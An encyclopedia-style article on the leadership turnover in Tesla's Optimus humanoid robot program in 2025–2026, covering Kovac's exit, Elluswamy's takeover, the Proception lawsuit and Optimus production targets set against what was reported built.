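# Leadership changes in Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot program, 2025–2026

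## Optimus and the people who ran it before June 2025

Optimus is a human-shaped robot that the car maker Tesla has been developing since 2021. Tesla wants it to take over factory work first and household chores later, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has said it could be the biggest product of any kind. Milan Kovac led the robot's engineering from early 2022 until June 2025, when he resigned and Ashok Elluswamy took over the program. Both men made their careers on Tesla's Autopilot team, which writes the company's driver-assistance and self-driving software.

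### From the 2021 announcement to the robots of early 2025

Tesla announced the robot at its AI Day event on August 19, 2021. It had no machine to show, so a dancer in a unitard stood in for one. The company planned a robot 5 ft 8 in tall and 125 lb in weight, for work that Musk described as boring, repetitive and dangerous. It intended to run the robot on the same AI system as its self-driving cars, which helps explain why Autopilot engineers ended up in charge. A self-driving car and a walking factory robot both have to turn camera images into movements as they go. In June 2024, Musk told shareholders that Optimus also carried the same computer chip as Tesla's newest cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting transcript*.

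Tesla showed the first Optimus prototypes in September 2022. One walked onstage and waved, but a sleeker version could not yet stand on its own, and staff had to bring it out. *Milan Kovac ran Elon Musk's most important project* (Hetzner, 2025) reproduces a post in which Kovac later summed up the following year. He wrote that the team had gone from an exploratory prototype, nicknamed Bumblebee, to Optimus Gen 1, a steadier robot of Tesla's own design that often walked without falling and without a safety frame above it. Tesla showed a slimmer second generation in December 2023. Its hands had 11 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and in November 2024 the company showed a new hand with 22.

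Much of the work in these years went into parts. A humanoid needs many small, strong actuators, each a motor with gearing that moves one joint. Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla had "tried desperately" to use existing actuators and sensors before it decided to design them all itself. He had explained to shareholders in June 2024 that the world makes plenty of electric motors, but no supply chain existed for the motors, gearboxes and sensors that a humanoid needs. Musk presented this as a barrier to start-ups, but it was also a burden for Tesla, which could not simply order more parts when it wanted more robots.

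By that June 2024 meeting, two robots at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, were taking battery cells off a production line and placing them in a shipping container. Trudell reported for Bloomberg that "quite a few" others walked around the company's offices in Palo Alto. Musk predicted that more than 1,000 Optimus robots, perhaps a few thousand, would be working at Tesla in 2025.

A forecast like that is a production target, meaning the number of robots that Tesla or Musk said the company would build by a given date. The production rate is the number Tesla builds in a week or a month. Line capacity is the number a finished production line could build in a year if it ran as designed. The three numbers can differ greatly. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla noted that "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate" and listed both Optimus lines, in California and Texas,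 as under construction, with no capacity figure for either.

The robots' public appearances don't reliably show what they could do on their own. At Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus prototypes tended bar and chatted with guests, partly under remote control by people (teleoperation).

### Kovac, Elluswamy and who answered to whom

Kovac studied electrical engineering in Belgium and worked at companies including Sony and SoftKinetic, which made depth-sensing cameras. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla closely, used his LinkedIn page to trace his rise. Tesla hired him in April 2016 as a staff software engineer on Autopilot and made him an engineering manager that June. He became senior engineering manager in January 2018 and director of Autopilot software engineering in May 2019. In early 2022 he also took on the robot, as director of Optimus and Autopilot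 engineering.

Chris Walti, who left Tesla in 2022, was the first leader of the robot team. Hetzner writes that Kovac had run the program "since its inception", but Kovac joined after it had begun. *Departure of Tesla's humanoid robot boss caps tough week for Elon Musk* (Mathews, 2025) quotes his farewell post, in which he dated his move to the robot group to early 2022. Tesla had announced the robot the previous August. Kovac recalled that the group's only equipment when he arrived was "a couple Kuka arms", mounted upside down. Kuka makes industrial robot arms that weld and lift in car factories. He therefore inherited a plan and some borrowed hardware, and nearly all of the program's walking hardware dates from his time.

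In September 2024 Tesla made Kovac vice president of Optimus. The promotion became public in mid-October, when he and Elluswamy both changed their LinkedIn pages. Some outlets later called Kovac a "senior vice president", but the evidence contradicts this. Hyundai, which took him on as an adviser in January 2026, listed his last Tesla post as "Vice President, Optimus" in a profile included in The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Appoints AI and Robotics Authority Milan Kovac as Advisor*. Kovac described himself in May 2025 as "VP, Head of Engineering" for Optimus. Tesla's senior vice president at the time of the promotions was Tom Zhu, who ran the car business.

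Elluswamy joined Tesla in January 2014 as an Autopilot software engineer, well over a year before the company launched the first version of the system, and Teslarati infers that he was probably one of the team's first members. He became director of Autopilot software, then vice president in charge of Autopilot and AI software in the same round of promotions as Kovac. On June 2, 2025, four days before Kovac left, Musk posted that both men were "key people" in Tesla's AI work who had "been there from the beginning", as quoted in The Star's *Tesla's head of Optimus humanoid robot programme exits company* (2025).

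Tesla's reporting lines are harder to establish than its job titles. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk Confidante Afshar to Oversee Tesla Sales in US, Europe* (2024) gives the clearest indication, describing Kovac and Elluswamy as "lieutenants" whom Musk had promoted to run key parts of the business. That suggests they were peers who both reported to Musk, with Kovac running the robot program and Elluswamy the self-driving software. Musk kept the public role for himself. According to the Bloomberg reporter Ed Ludlow, people at Tesla had discussed having Kovac and Elluswamy present at "We, Robot", but Musk wanted to keep the event "high level". Musk also made the forecasts of how many robots Tesla would build and what they would be worth.

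### The dancing videos of May 2025

The last well-known work from Kovac's time was a pair of short videos. *Elon Musk shares Tesla's Optimus robot dancing with human-like agility* (Ngo, 2025) dates the first to May 13, 2025. In this six-second video, the robot sways and moves its arms and legs in rhythm, with a cable hanging from its back. Kovac said the cable was there only in case the robot fell, as reported in Xataka On's *Tesla's Optimus Robot Proves It's Got the Moves in a Recent Video*. In the second video, from the same week, Optimus performed ballet steps without the cable.

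Kovac wrote that the footage ran at real speed and that the robot's movements were "fully learned in simulation & zero-shot transferred to real". Teslarati's *Tesla VP shares key insights on latest Optimus dance demos* reproduces the post.

"Learned in simulation" means that the control software was trained in a physics program, on a virtual copy of the robot. Tesla used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. The virtual robot tries a movement, the program scores the attempt (higher, for example, for staying upright and following the dance), and the training adjusts the control software towards whatever scored well. After enough rounds, the virtual robot can dance. The main advantage of this method is that the virtual robot can fall repeatedly without breaking anything.

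"Zero-shot transferred to real" means that engineers then loaded the finished control software onto a physical Optimus and it worked without further training. This is the harder part, because no simulation matches reality exactly. Simulated joint friction is slightly off, for example, and real motors respond a little late. Kovac named one remedy, domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulated weights, frictions and delays between training runs so that the software learns to handle a range of slightly different robots, ideally including the real one.

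A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the chip maker Nvidia closed the gap differently. It recorded its humanoids as they moved, replayed the recordings in simulation to find where the two differed, and trained the model to compensate, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*. Kovac claimed that the dance needed no such extra training. But he also said that Tesla had made "significant improvements" to its simulated robot, and those may well have drawn on measurements of the real one.

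The evidence for all this is the footage and Kovac's word. There is little reason to doubt either, since the techniques are standard in robotics, but for the same reason the dance did not put Tesla ahead of its competitors. heise online's *Tesla Optimus Bot* judged the humanoids of the Chinese company Unitree to be more advanced in movement, though also from videos. A dance is a fixed routine that tests balance and control of the whole body, and Kovac expected the same methods to carry over to sturdier walking. It does not test whether the robot can pick things up or generalize, which means doing tasks or handling settings for which nobody specifically programmed or trained it. Musk said that week that the robot was still very far from its final form, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk clarifies shocking Optimus fact*.

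Kovac turned to useful tasks about a week later. In a LinkedIn post, *Having Optimus learn straight from internet videos* (Kovac, 2025), he wrote that Tesla could now transfer "a big chunk of the learning" to its robots directly from videos of people at work. So far this worked only with footage shot from the worker's own viewpoint. The aim was to use ordinary internet clips, which mostly show people from an observer's viewpoint. Kovac explained that training on recordings of teleoperated robots alone was slower and took more staff. To collect movement data, Tesla was then recruiting people to walk test routes for more than seven hours a day in motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets.

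### What Musk said Optimus was worth

Kovac mattered more to Tesla's shareholders than a head of engineering normally would to a car maker's, because Musk had tied most of the company's future value to Optimus, the robot Kovac was building.

At the June 2024 meeting Musk called Optimus a "$25 trillion market cap situation", referring to the total value of a company's shares, but gave no date. According to Quartz's arithmetic, people would buy a billion humanoid robots a year, and Tesla would supply a tenth of them, or 100 million. Each would cost about $10,000 to make and sell for $20,000, for a total profit of $1 trillion a year. If investors then valued Optimus at 20 to 25 times annual profit, as they do many successful companies, it would be worth $20 trillion to $25 trillion. Tesla closed that day at about $580 billion, and all the companies in the S&P 500 were together worth $45.5 trillion,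 according to NBC Miami's *Elon Musk claims Optimus robots could make Tesla a $25 trillion company*.

The multiplication is correct, so the valuation depends on the inputs. Fortune (2024) objected to the assumed number of buyers. A billion a year is closer to smartphone sales, and smartphones cost far less than $20,000, while worldwide sales of new cars peak at about 100 million a year. On Musk's figures, Tesla alone would sell as many robots as all car makers together sell cars. The investor Jim Chanos, a long-standing critic of Tesla, said the resulting valuation equalled about 30% of the world's annual economic output. His comparison shows the scale of the claim but does not refute it, because it sets a company's value against a single year's production.

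The profit per robot also looks hard to sustain, because it would have to be half the selling price in a market with many competitors. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *As EV sales continue to plummet, Elon Musk says Optimus robots will* that the California start-up K-Scale Labs had developed a humanoid priced at $9,000 by September 2025.

Professional forecasts at the time were far lower than Musk's, but they estimated yearly sales by all manufacturers, while he was talking about the value of one company. Goldman Sachs forecast in *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) that 1.4 million robots would ship by 2035. When Kovac left, most research firms valued the market in the low single-digit billions of dollars and expected it to be worth between $15 billion and $80 billion in 2032, according to Electrek's *Tesla's head of Optimus humanoid robot leaves the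 '$25 trillion' product behind*.

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025), the most generous of the forecasts, predicted a market of about $5 trillion by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. It also predicted that a humanoid in rich countries would still cost $50,000 in 2050, more than double the price Musk used in his calculation. Musk had said that Optimus could bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue. Electrek took this as a yearly figure, which would mean that Tesla alone could earn twice what Morgan Stanley forecast for the whole industry in 2050.

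One of the most optimistic valuations of Tesla did not depend on Optimus. In June 2024 Ark Invest, a Tesla shareholder, forecast that the company would be worth more than $8 trillion by 2029, based on driverless taxis. Brett Winton, the firm's chief futurist, said on the day Kovac left that its five-year model did not directly include Optimus. That does not rule out a large payoff from the robot in the 2030s or later.

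On September 1, 2025, after Kovac had left, Musk wrote that about 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from Optimus. He had given shareholders a similar estimate the year before, valuing self-driving transport at $5 trillion to $7 trillion and Optimus at $25 trillion, or roughly four fifths of the total. Tesla's car business had weakened in the meantime. Rogelberg reported that the company's worldwide sales fell 13% in the first half of 2025 and that its deliveries in the European Union dropped 40% in July. Bloomberg's *Tesla Will Derive 80% of Its Value From Optimus Robot, Musk Says* (2025) described the robots as still "a ways off from generating revenue".

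## The departures of Kovac and other senior staff, and Elluswamy's takeover

Bloomberg reported Kovac's resignation on the afternoon of Friday, June 6, 2025, before he announced it himself. The report, which The Star also carried, cited a person familiar with the matter. The person said that Kovac had told colleagues that day he was leaving immediately, and that Elluswamy would take responsibility for Optimus. Kovac, Elluswamy and Musk did not reply to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

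Kovac confirmed the news on X later that afternoon. He wrote that he had made the most difficult decision of his life that week and would be "moving out of my position". He said he had been away from home for too long and needed to spend more time with family abroad. Mathews quotes him as insisting that this was "the only reason" and had "absolutely nothing to do with anything else".

Kovac called his support for Musk and the team "ironclad", credited the team with the robot, and wrote that his departure "will not change a thing". Musk replied on X the same day. He thanked Kovac for his "outstanding contribution to Tesla over the past decade" and said it had been an honor to work with him, as Hetzner reported.

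The day before, Tesla had lost $152 billion in market value, its largest one-day loss ever, while Musk and President Trump traded insults online. The timing may be why Kovac ruled out other motives so firmly. Nobody has produced evidence that the quarrel influenced his decision.

### Why Kovac left

Kovac's post is the only first-hand account of his reasons. Bloomberg's source said when he would leave and who would replace him, but gave no motive. Other explanations came from commentators, some of whom pointed to working conditions. Brett Winton of Ark Invest told Bloomberg Television that day that Musk was "not an easy person to work for" because he "drives people hard", though he thought the pressure necessary. Hetzner wrote that it was not unusual for key staff to give in to the "brutal grind" of working for Musk. He compared the loss to that of Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's director of artificial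 intelligence, who had left three years earlier.

Winton and Hetzner were describing Tesla in general, and neither claimed to know that Kovac left because of exhaustion. Overwork would also fit the reason Kovac gave, since long hours far from home are hard on a family.

Fred Lambert, editor of the electric-car news site Electrek, was more skeptical. He accepted the personal reason as true, but noted that people often give such reasons and then soon join another company. He also doubted that Kovac would leave if he believed his product would soon be worth trillions.

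Lambert's argument has some force, because senior Tesla staff usually receive part of their pay in stock and give up some of it if they leave early. Anyone who expected the share price to multiply within a few years would have had a strong reason to stay. But Kovac could keep any Tesla shares he already owned, so he could profit from Optimus without working on it. After nine years at the company, he may also have had enough money that earning more mattered less to him than his family. The argument is also more about Musk's valuation than about the robot. Kovac could have thought $25 trillion was absurd, or decades away, and still have considered Optimus promising. Lambert himself held roughly that view. He was optimistic about humanoids and thought Tesla could do well in them, but he believed the opportunity was far smaller than Musk described.

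Kovac's claim that his departure would change nothing is harder to accept than his statement that he was leaving for family reasons. He had led the robot's engineering for more than three years, and if Bloomberg's source was right that he left on the day he told his colleagues, most of them had no time for a handover. Ryan Donnelly, who ran Tesla's recruiting in North America, also publicly called him "the glue that held things together", though this doesn't prove much because people flatter departing colleagues.

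### The advisory role at Hyundai

On January 16, 2026, the South Korean car maker Hyundai Motor Group announced that it would appoint Kovac as an adviser and planned to nominate him to the board of Boston Dynamics, its American subsidiary, as an outside director, meaning one who is not a manager of the company. Yang, in *Hyundai Motor Group to appoint former head of Tesla’s humanoid robot program*, reported that Kovac would contribute to discussions of medium- and long-term strategy and of how to sell the group's robots, which include the humanoid Atlas, the four-legged Spot and the warehouse robot Stretch. Hyundai had shown the production version of Atlas a week before the announcement, and wanted a factory that could build 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

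Lambert called the appointment "a devastating indictment" of Tesla's program in Electrek's *Hyundai's Boston Dynamics scoops up Tesla's former Optimus head Milan Kovac* (2026). He argued that Kovac had given up a potential fortune in stock options and was now helping a direct competitor. He wrote that Kovac's exit had thrown the program into disarray and forced the redesign that delayed production, but he gave no evidence that the exit was the cause. Tesla stopped ordering parts in the same month that Kovac resigned, so the design problems may well have come first.

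Kovac's Hyundai roles are compatible with his stated reason for leaving. Advisers and outside directors normally work part-time, so someone who had moved to be near family abroad could easily accept both roles. A full-time engineering job in California in the summer of 2025 would have been much harder to reconcile with his post on X. But an engineer who had quit in frustration might also have waited seven months and then taken advisory work, so the appointment doesn't confirm his account.

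Kovac's decision to advise Hyundai, a competitor, shows that he still wanted to work on humanoids, despite the "Tesla team forever" in his farewell. It is weak evidence about the state of Optimus, because Hyundai had good reason to want the former head of Tesla's program whether that program was going well or badly.

### One leader for the cars and the robot

Elluswamy, like Kovac, came from Autopilot software, but he now held two jobs that Tesla had previously given to two vice presidents.

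There were practical arguments for combining the two projects. The cars and the robot used the same chip, both needed expensive computers for training, and Tesla wanted them to run on the same AI system. While Kovac and Elluswamy were peers, Musk presumably had to settle any dispute over computers or AI engineers. Now Elluswamy could move engineers and computers between the projects himself. But he also had to divide his attention between the robot and self-driving, which was more mature and already had paying customers.

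The overlap between the projects also has limits. Tesla can train its driving software on video from its customers' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. And a driving-software team works with a finished car, whereas Optimus's body was still changing. Kovac described the difficulties with its hand in a November 2024 post, which Tesla (2025) quoted in a court complaint the following June. Engineers had moved all the hand's actuators into the forearm, which made the forearm heavier. They also had to give the fingers and palm a soft protective layer without dulling their sense of touch.

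Elluswamy, a software leader, was a natural choice to run Optimus if AI was the main thing holding the robot back. Ashish Kumar, who led the Optimus AI team until September 2025, wrote on leaving that "AI is the most significant bit to unlock humanoids", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Optimus AI Lead Departs for Meta*. But if the hands and actuators were the harder problems, Elluswamy would have to rely heavily on the hardware managers below him.

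As of late 2026, there seems to be no public account of who runs Optimus hardware and AI under Elluswamy, so outsiders can't tell how much of the robot's development he directs himself. The reports of Kovac's exit named only Elluswamy, and the reports of Kumar's exit named no new head of AI.

### Bernholtz and Kumar

Zackary Bernholtz left Tesla for Figure, an American company that also develops humanoid robots, shortly before Kovac resigned. He had been at Tesla for seven years, most recently as a staff technical program manager. Technical program managers typically coordinate schedules and teams, and "staff" is a grade for experienced employees, not executives. Lambert reported the move in his article on Kovac but gave no exact date or reason.

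Kumar's exit mattered more. He had joined Tesla in July 2023, the year he received his doctorate in artificial intelligence from Berkeley, and led the Optimus AI team for about two years. In September 2025 he announced on X that he was leaving, and he joined Meta as a research scientist. His farewell post praised the team's work, including its switch to reinforcement learning, and called his time there "an incredible ride". Tesla had lost the head of the robot program and the head of its AI work in less than four months.

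Meta was then offering AI researchers very large pay packages, and some Tesla shareholders accused Kumar of leaving for the money. He answered that the "financial upside at Tesla was significantly larger" and that he would have stayed if money had been his aim. He did not say what had attracted him to Meta.

In Electrek's *Tesla loses another Optimus robot leader, and upsets TSLA stock gamblers*, Lambert suggested that Kumar might have left because Musk's promises for the robot would not come true. That fits poorly with Kumar's answer to the shareholders. If he thought Tesla offered the larger upside, he presumably expected its shares to hold their value or rise. But he may only have been polite about a former employer, or have been comparing what the two companies could pay in a good case rather than what he expected to receive.

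In October 2026 it emerged that Kumar had co-founded a company. It develops robots for work normally done by highly skilled people in industries such as manufacturing and aerospace, according to The Information's *Former Tesla Optimus Lead is Launching an Industrial Robot Startup*, which cited two people. The robots are not humanoid. That choice is more informative than his move to Meta, because it suggests that he saw a better opening outside humanoids, at least for a new company. But a start-up has to avoid fields where much larger competitors are already spending billions, so he may not have lost faith in humanoids. He may also have wanted to avoid Tesla's trade secrets, since Tesla had already sued another former Optimus engineer over a robotics start-up.

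### Tesla v. Proception

Tesla sued that engineer, Zhongjie "Jay" Li, and his company, Proception, on June 11, 2025, five days after Kovac's resignation. *Tesla sues ex-Optimus engineer alleging theft of robotic trade secrets* (Hull, 2025) covered the lawsuit and also mentioned Kovac's exit. But Li had left Tesla nearly nine months before Kovac did, so his departure was not part of a wave of resignations in the summer of 2025.

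Li worked at Tesla from August 22, 2022, to September 13, 2024. He started on the Optimus sensor team, whose work included the hands. On July 1, 2024, he moved to a team that worked on the computer in the robot's chest. Tesla alleged that he kept opening files about the hands until he left, although he had no reason to after the move.

In its complaint, Tesla alleged that Li used a personal iPhone on July 13 to download two documents with diagrams and specifications for the hand's sensors. On August 22 he allegedly opened a 353-slide presentation on the sense of touch in robot hands. On his last day he allegedly stopped using his Tesla laptop at 2 p.m. but kept opening company files from his phone until 8:55 p.m. Tesla also listed searches he had made on his work computer, including one about whether the start-up investor Y Combinator funds companies.

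Proception was formed six days after Li left. In March 2025 it announced that it had built advanced humanoid hands. Tesla argued that nobody could do this so quickly without inside knowledge, and said the start-up had achieved in months what had taken Tesla more than four years and billions of dollars. The comparison was lopsided, because elsewhere in the complaint Tesla put its spending on the hand at "millions of dollars" and used "billions" for the whole robot.

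Tesla also had stronger evidence of what Li had opened than of what Proception had done with it. Tesla based its allegation of copying mainly on how quickly the start-up had progressed and on similarities between the two hands' movements in a YouTube video.

Li and Proception did not respond to Hull's requests for comment when Tesla sued. In November 2025 the federal court denied Tesla a preliminary injunction, which would have barred Proception from shipping any robotics products while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) reported that Tesla had adequately identified its trade secrets and shown that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, but had not shown that it was likely to prove that the defendants had misappropriated those secrets. The ruling did not clear Li, because the court was only judging Tesla's chances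 before a trial.

The two sides settled and Tesla dismissed the case in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *A former Tesla Optimus engineer settled a trade secret lawsuit* (2026). World IP Review's *Tesla settles Proception dispute as robotics tensions rise* also reported the settlement. Tesla's allegations remain unproven because the case never went to trial.

Li called the lawsuit "a resilience test, or pressure test". Proception raised $11 million and began shipping its first hands to researchers and robotics companies. Li, who is not a neutral source, added that he would not be surprised if Tesla eventually asked Proception for help with its own hands.

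The Next Web says Li led electronics on Optimus. In its complaint, Tesla says he worked on two of the robot's teams but does not call him the leader of either. His departure is better evidence of how much investors will pay for experience with robot hands than of problems in the program's leadership.

### Departures in 2026 and turnover elsewhere at Tesla

No further senior departure from Optimus seems to have become public in 2026. The closest case is Shishuang Sun, Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design, who joined the chip start-up DensityAI in July. Lambert's *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* (2026) links Sun's work to Autopilot and to Dojo, Tesla's project to build its own supercomputer for AI training. Former members of the Dojo team founded DensityAI. Sun was therefore not an Optimus engineer as Kumar was, but the loss could still affect the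 robot. According to DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026), Tesla was developing its own chips for robotics as well as AI, and it had also lost another senior hardware leader.

Tesla was also losing senior people in its car business. Omead Afshar, who had overseen sales and manufacturing in North America, left in 2025. Troy Jones, the vice president for North American sales and service, left the same year after 15 years at the company. Raj Jegannathan, who took charge of sales in the region in 2025, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla IT Executive Leaves Months After Being Named to Sales Role* (2026) reported.

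## Production targets and what was built, 2025–2026

At the start of 2025, Musk predicted that Tesla would build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. By the summer it had built at most about 1,000, and in January 2026 Musk said that none of the robots was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Production rose sharply in 2026, but by then Musk had stopped predicting how many robots Tesla would build.

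Tesla's quarterly updates report how many cars it built but not how many robots. The targets below mostly come from Musk or Tesla on the record, while the counts of finished robots come from unnamed sources. For 2025, *Tesla halts Optimus robot production plans as hardware woes mount* (Liao and Wang, 2025) relied on sources among China's parts suppliers. For 2026, the main account is The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which Lambert (2026) summarized in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*.

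| Date | Who said it | Target or report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Musk | High production for other companies in 2026 | Musk later moved first deliveries to around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | Musk | Roughly 10,000 robots in 2025, more realistically several thousand | Tesla missed the 10,000 |
| March 2025 | Musk | At least 5,000 in 2025 | Tesla reportedly gave up this goal by October |
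| Mid-2025 | Unnamed sources | Goal for 2025 cut to 2,000 | Tesla seems to have published no total for the year |
| Mid-June 2025 | Unnamed sources, in Liao and Wang | Parts orders halted for a redesign of about two months | Output stayed far below the 5,000 goal |
| January 2026 | Tesla | V3 unveiling in the first quarter | Musk moved it to mid-2026 |
| January 2026 | Tesla | First production line to start before the end of 2026 | Tesla announced the start in October |
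| April 2026 | Musk | Production to start in late July or August | Unnamed sources reported several hundred robots a week in August |
| September 2026 | Unnamed sources, in Lambert | A line capable of over 1,000 a week by year-end | Still open in early December |
| October 2026 | Musk | First outside customers around the end of 2027 | Still ahead |

### The targets for 2025

In January, Musk said that Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000 robots, but that several thousand was a more realistic result. His March goal of at least 5,000 was consistent with that estimate, so it was a smaller retreat than the drop from 10,000 implies. The reported cut to 2,000, which Tesla didn't announce, was a real reduction.

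Kovac resigned on June 6, and Tesla stopped ordering parts around the middle of that month. According to Liao and Wang, it put off further purchases while engineers revised the hardware, but did not explicitly cancel its existing orders. It planned to resume buying parts once it had improved the design and set a new production schedule. The sources expected the revision to take about two months.

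That delay alone made it very unlikely that Tesla would build 5,000 robots. By the end of May, the same sources said, Tesla had secured enough parts for 1,200 robots and finished close to 1,000. If it had resumed production in mid-August, it would have had to build the other 4,000 in about 20 weeks, or about 200 a week. Even if it built the first 1,000 entirely between January and May, it averaged only about 46 a week.

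In October 2025, reports based on unnamed sources said that Tesla had abandoned its goal of building 5,000 robots. Musk's June 2024 forecast that more than 1,000 robots would be at work in 2025 was also wrong. In January 2026 he conceded that none were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Even so, Tesla may well have built close to 1,000 robots.

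### Two counts of the robots built in 2025

Reports of how many robots Tesla had finished by mid-2025 are hard to reconcile. Liao and Wang put the number at close to 1,000 by the end of May, while The Information's sources spoke of "hundreds" by late July.

The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since 900 robots would be both "hundreds" and "close to 1,000". But someone who knew the total was 900 would more naturally say "nearly a thousand", so The Information's sources probably had a lower number in mind. The later date doesn't explain the gap, because a halt in production couldn't reduce the number already built.

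The sources may have counted different things. Parts suppliers know how many sets of components they have shipped, but less about what happens to them inside Tesla's factory. They might have counted a robot as complete when Tesla had the parts for it, or included machines that still lacked working hands. Liao and Wang don't define "completed" or say whether the total included robots from before 2025. The lower figure is probably the safer estimate of working robots, though neither report is conclusive.

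By either count, Tesla was far short of 5,000. To reach even the 2,000 goal, it would have had to at least double its total in the second half of the year, during a redesign.

### Turning a car line into a robot line

In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making the Model S and Model X and use their space at its Fremont factory for Optimus. It planned to start the first robot production line before the end of the year and eventually make a million robots a year, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). MarketBeat (2026) noted that executives expected a slow start and no significant contribution to Tesla's results at first.

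Musk described the conversion on a call with investors in April (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). The last cars were due in early May. Tesla had already begun taking apart the equipment that made their smaller components, and it would remove the final assembly line last, after the cars were finished. It then had to install the robot line, wire it and test every machine. Musk hoped to complete the change in four months and start production in late July or August, which he called "an insanely fast speed".

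Musk refused to forecast how many robots the line would make in 2026. He said Optimus has about 10,000 different parts, and a shortage or fault in any one of them could hold up the rest. Output would therefore move as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". Electrek, usually critical of Musk's forecasts, credited him with being more measured this time. His explanation is reasonable, but it left investors without a number to hold Tesla to. Musk had given targets for 2025 even though the machine was similarly new and its output was also hard to predict.

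By the July update, Tesla had removed the car lines and was still installing the equipment for Optimus. In its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company expected production to start "soon" and planned to use the first robots to collect training data. On the accompanying call, transcribed by AllMind (2026), Musk said Optimus would be harder to scale than any product Tesla had made. He again cited the lack of an existing supply chain and warned that the first stage of the production increase would be "quite flat and long".

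The Information's sources described a faster start. They said Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026, during small-batch testing, and several hundred a week in August. If they were right, the start roughly met Musk's April schedule. The second-quarter rate was no higher than the average of up to 46 a week that the supplier count implies for early 2025, so Tesla's production rate had probably not grown in the year before that summer's increase.

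Tesla confirmed in its third-quarter update, published on October 21, that it had begun production on the high-volume line. It classed the line as an "Early Ramp" but gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Tesla called these the first robots it had built to production quality and considered its manufacturing process suitable for a commercial product.

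However, The Information had reported a month earlier that the V3 robots then being built were not the version Tesla intended to sell. That version still had to pass stricter durability and reliability tests. Tesla was using most of the V3s for testing, training and data collection.

Tesla had also been slow to show V3 to the public. In January it promised to unveil the robot in the first quarter. In April Musk moved the unveiling to "probably middle of this year", saying that the design worked but its appearance needed finishing. He also said he wanted to wait until closer to production because competitors studied Tesla's videos frame by frame and copied what they saw. In October he promised a video within a month or two, showing Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Fear of copying could explain a late unveiling, but not why Tesla kept announcing dates and then moving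 them.

### How far Fremont is from a million robots a year

The figure of one million robots a year is the line's capacity, and actual output can be far lower, as it was for some of Tesla's cars. Tesla's update for the third quarter of 2025 listed a capacity of 100,000 cars a year for the Model S and Model X line, but Electrek put sales of the two models at only about 30,000 a year by the end of their production run. Demand limited the car line, whereas parts and an unfinished design have limited Optimus so far.

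A capacity of a million robots a year is about 19,000 a week. (Musk's figure of 20,000 a week gives the same total over 50 working weeks.) The reports don't include an exact figure for "several hundred", but a tenfold increase from a few dozen suggests about 300 to 500, or roughly 1.6% to 2.6% of capacity. The reported aim for the end of 2026 is a line capable of building over 1,000 a week, a little more than 5% of capacity. Tesla could meet that aim without building 1,000 robots in any week.

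To reach full capacity from the August rate, Tesla would have to multiply its output by about 40 to 60, or double it five or six times. Musk said in October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line but would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach full speed (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Six doublings in a year would mean one every two months. Output grew faster than that over the summer, but it started from a few dozen robots a week, and Tesla was still changing parts of the design.

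If the Fremont line kept up 300 to 500 robots a week, roughly 2% of its capacity, from the start of August to the end of December, it would build about 6,600 to 11,000. Tesla would then reach approximately Musk's original figure for 2025, a year late. But there is no public evidence that the line has kept up that rate, and a shortage of one part could have stopped it for weeks.

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 300 to 500 a week, the first 10,000 would take about five to eight months to build. Production could therefore keep growing through much of 2027 without Tesla selling any robots.

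Tesla is also preparing a second line at its Texas factory. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives this line a long-term design capacity of 10 million robots a year, ten times Fremont's. Musk expected production there to start around the summer of 2027, which on his timetable is before the first line reaches full speed.

### When outside customers will get robots

In July 2024 Musk hoped Tesla would be producing Optimus in high volume for other companies in 2026. In April 2026 he thought Optimus would probably be useful outside Tesla "sometime next year". In October he expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, after Tesla had solved the remaining problems with the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability. The first customers would use it for dangerous or repetitive industrial work, or for jobs that must run around the clock.

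The move from 2026 to the end of 2027 is a delay of one to two years, depending on which part of 2026 Musk originally meant. In July 2024 the promised deliveries were 17 to 29 months away, and about 27 months later, in October 2026, they were still about 14 months away. The delay may be longer than these dates suggest, because in 2024 Musk hoped for high production in 2026, while the October date was only for the first deliveries.

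The date has held up better during 2026. The end of 2027 is the very end of the period Musk gave in April. EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported on December 4 that he expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla's next AI chip, the AI5, which it intends to use in Optimus, was due to enter production in the second quarter.

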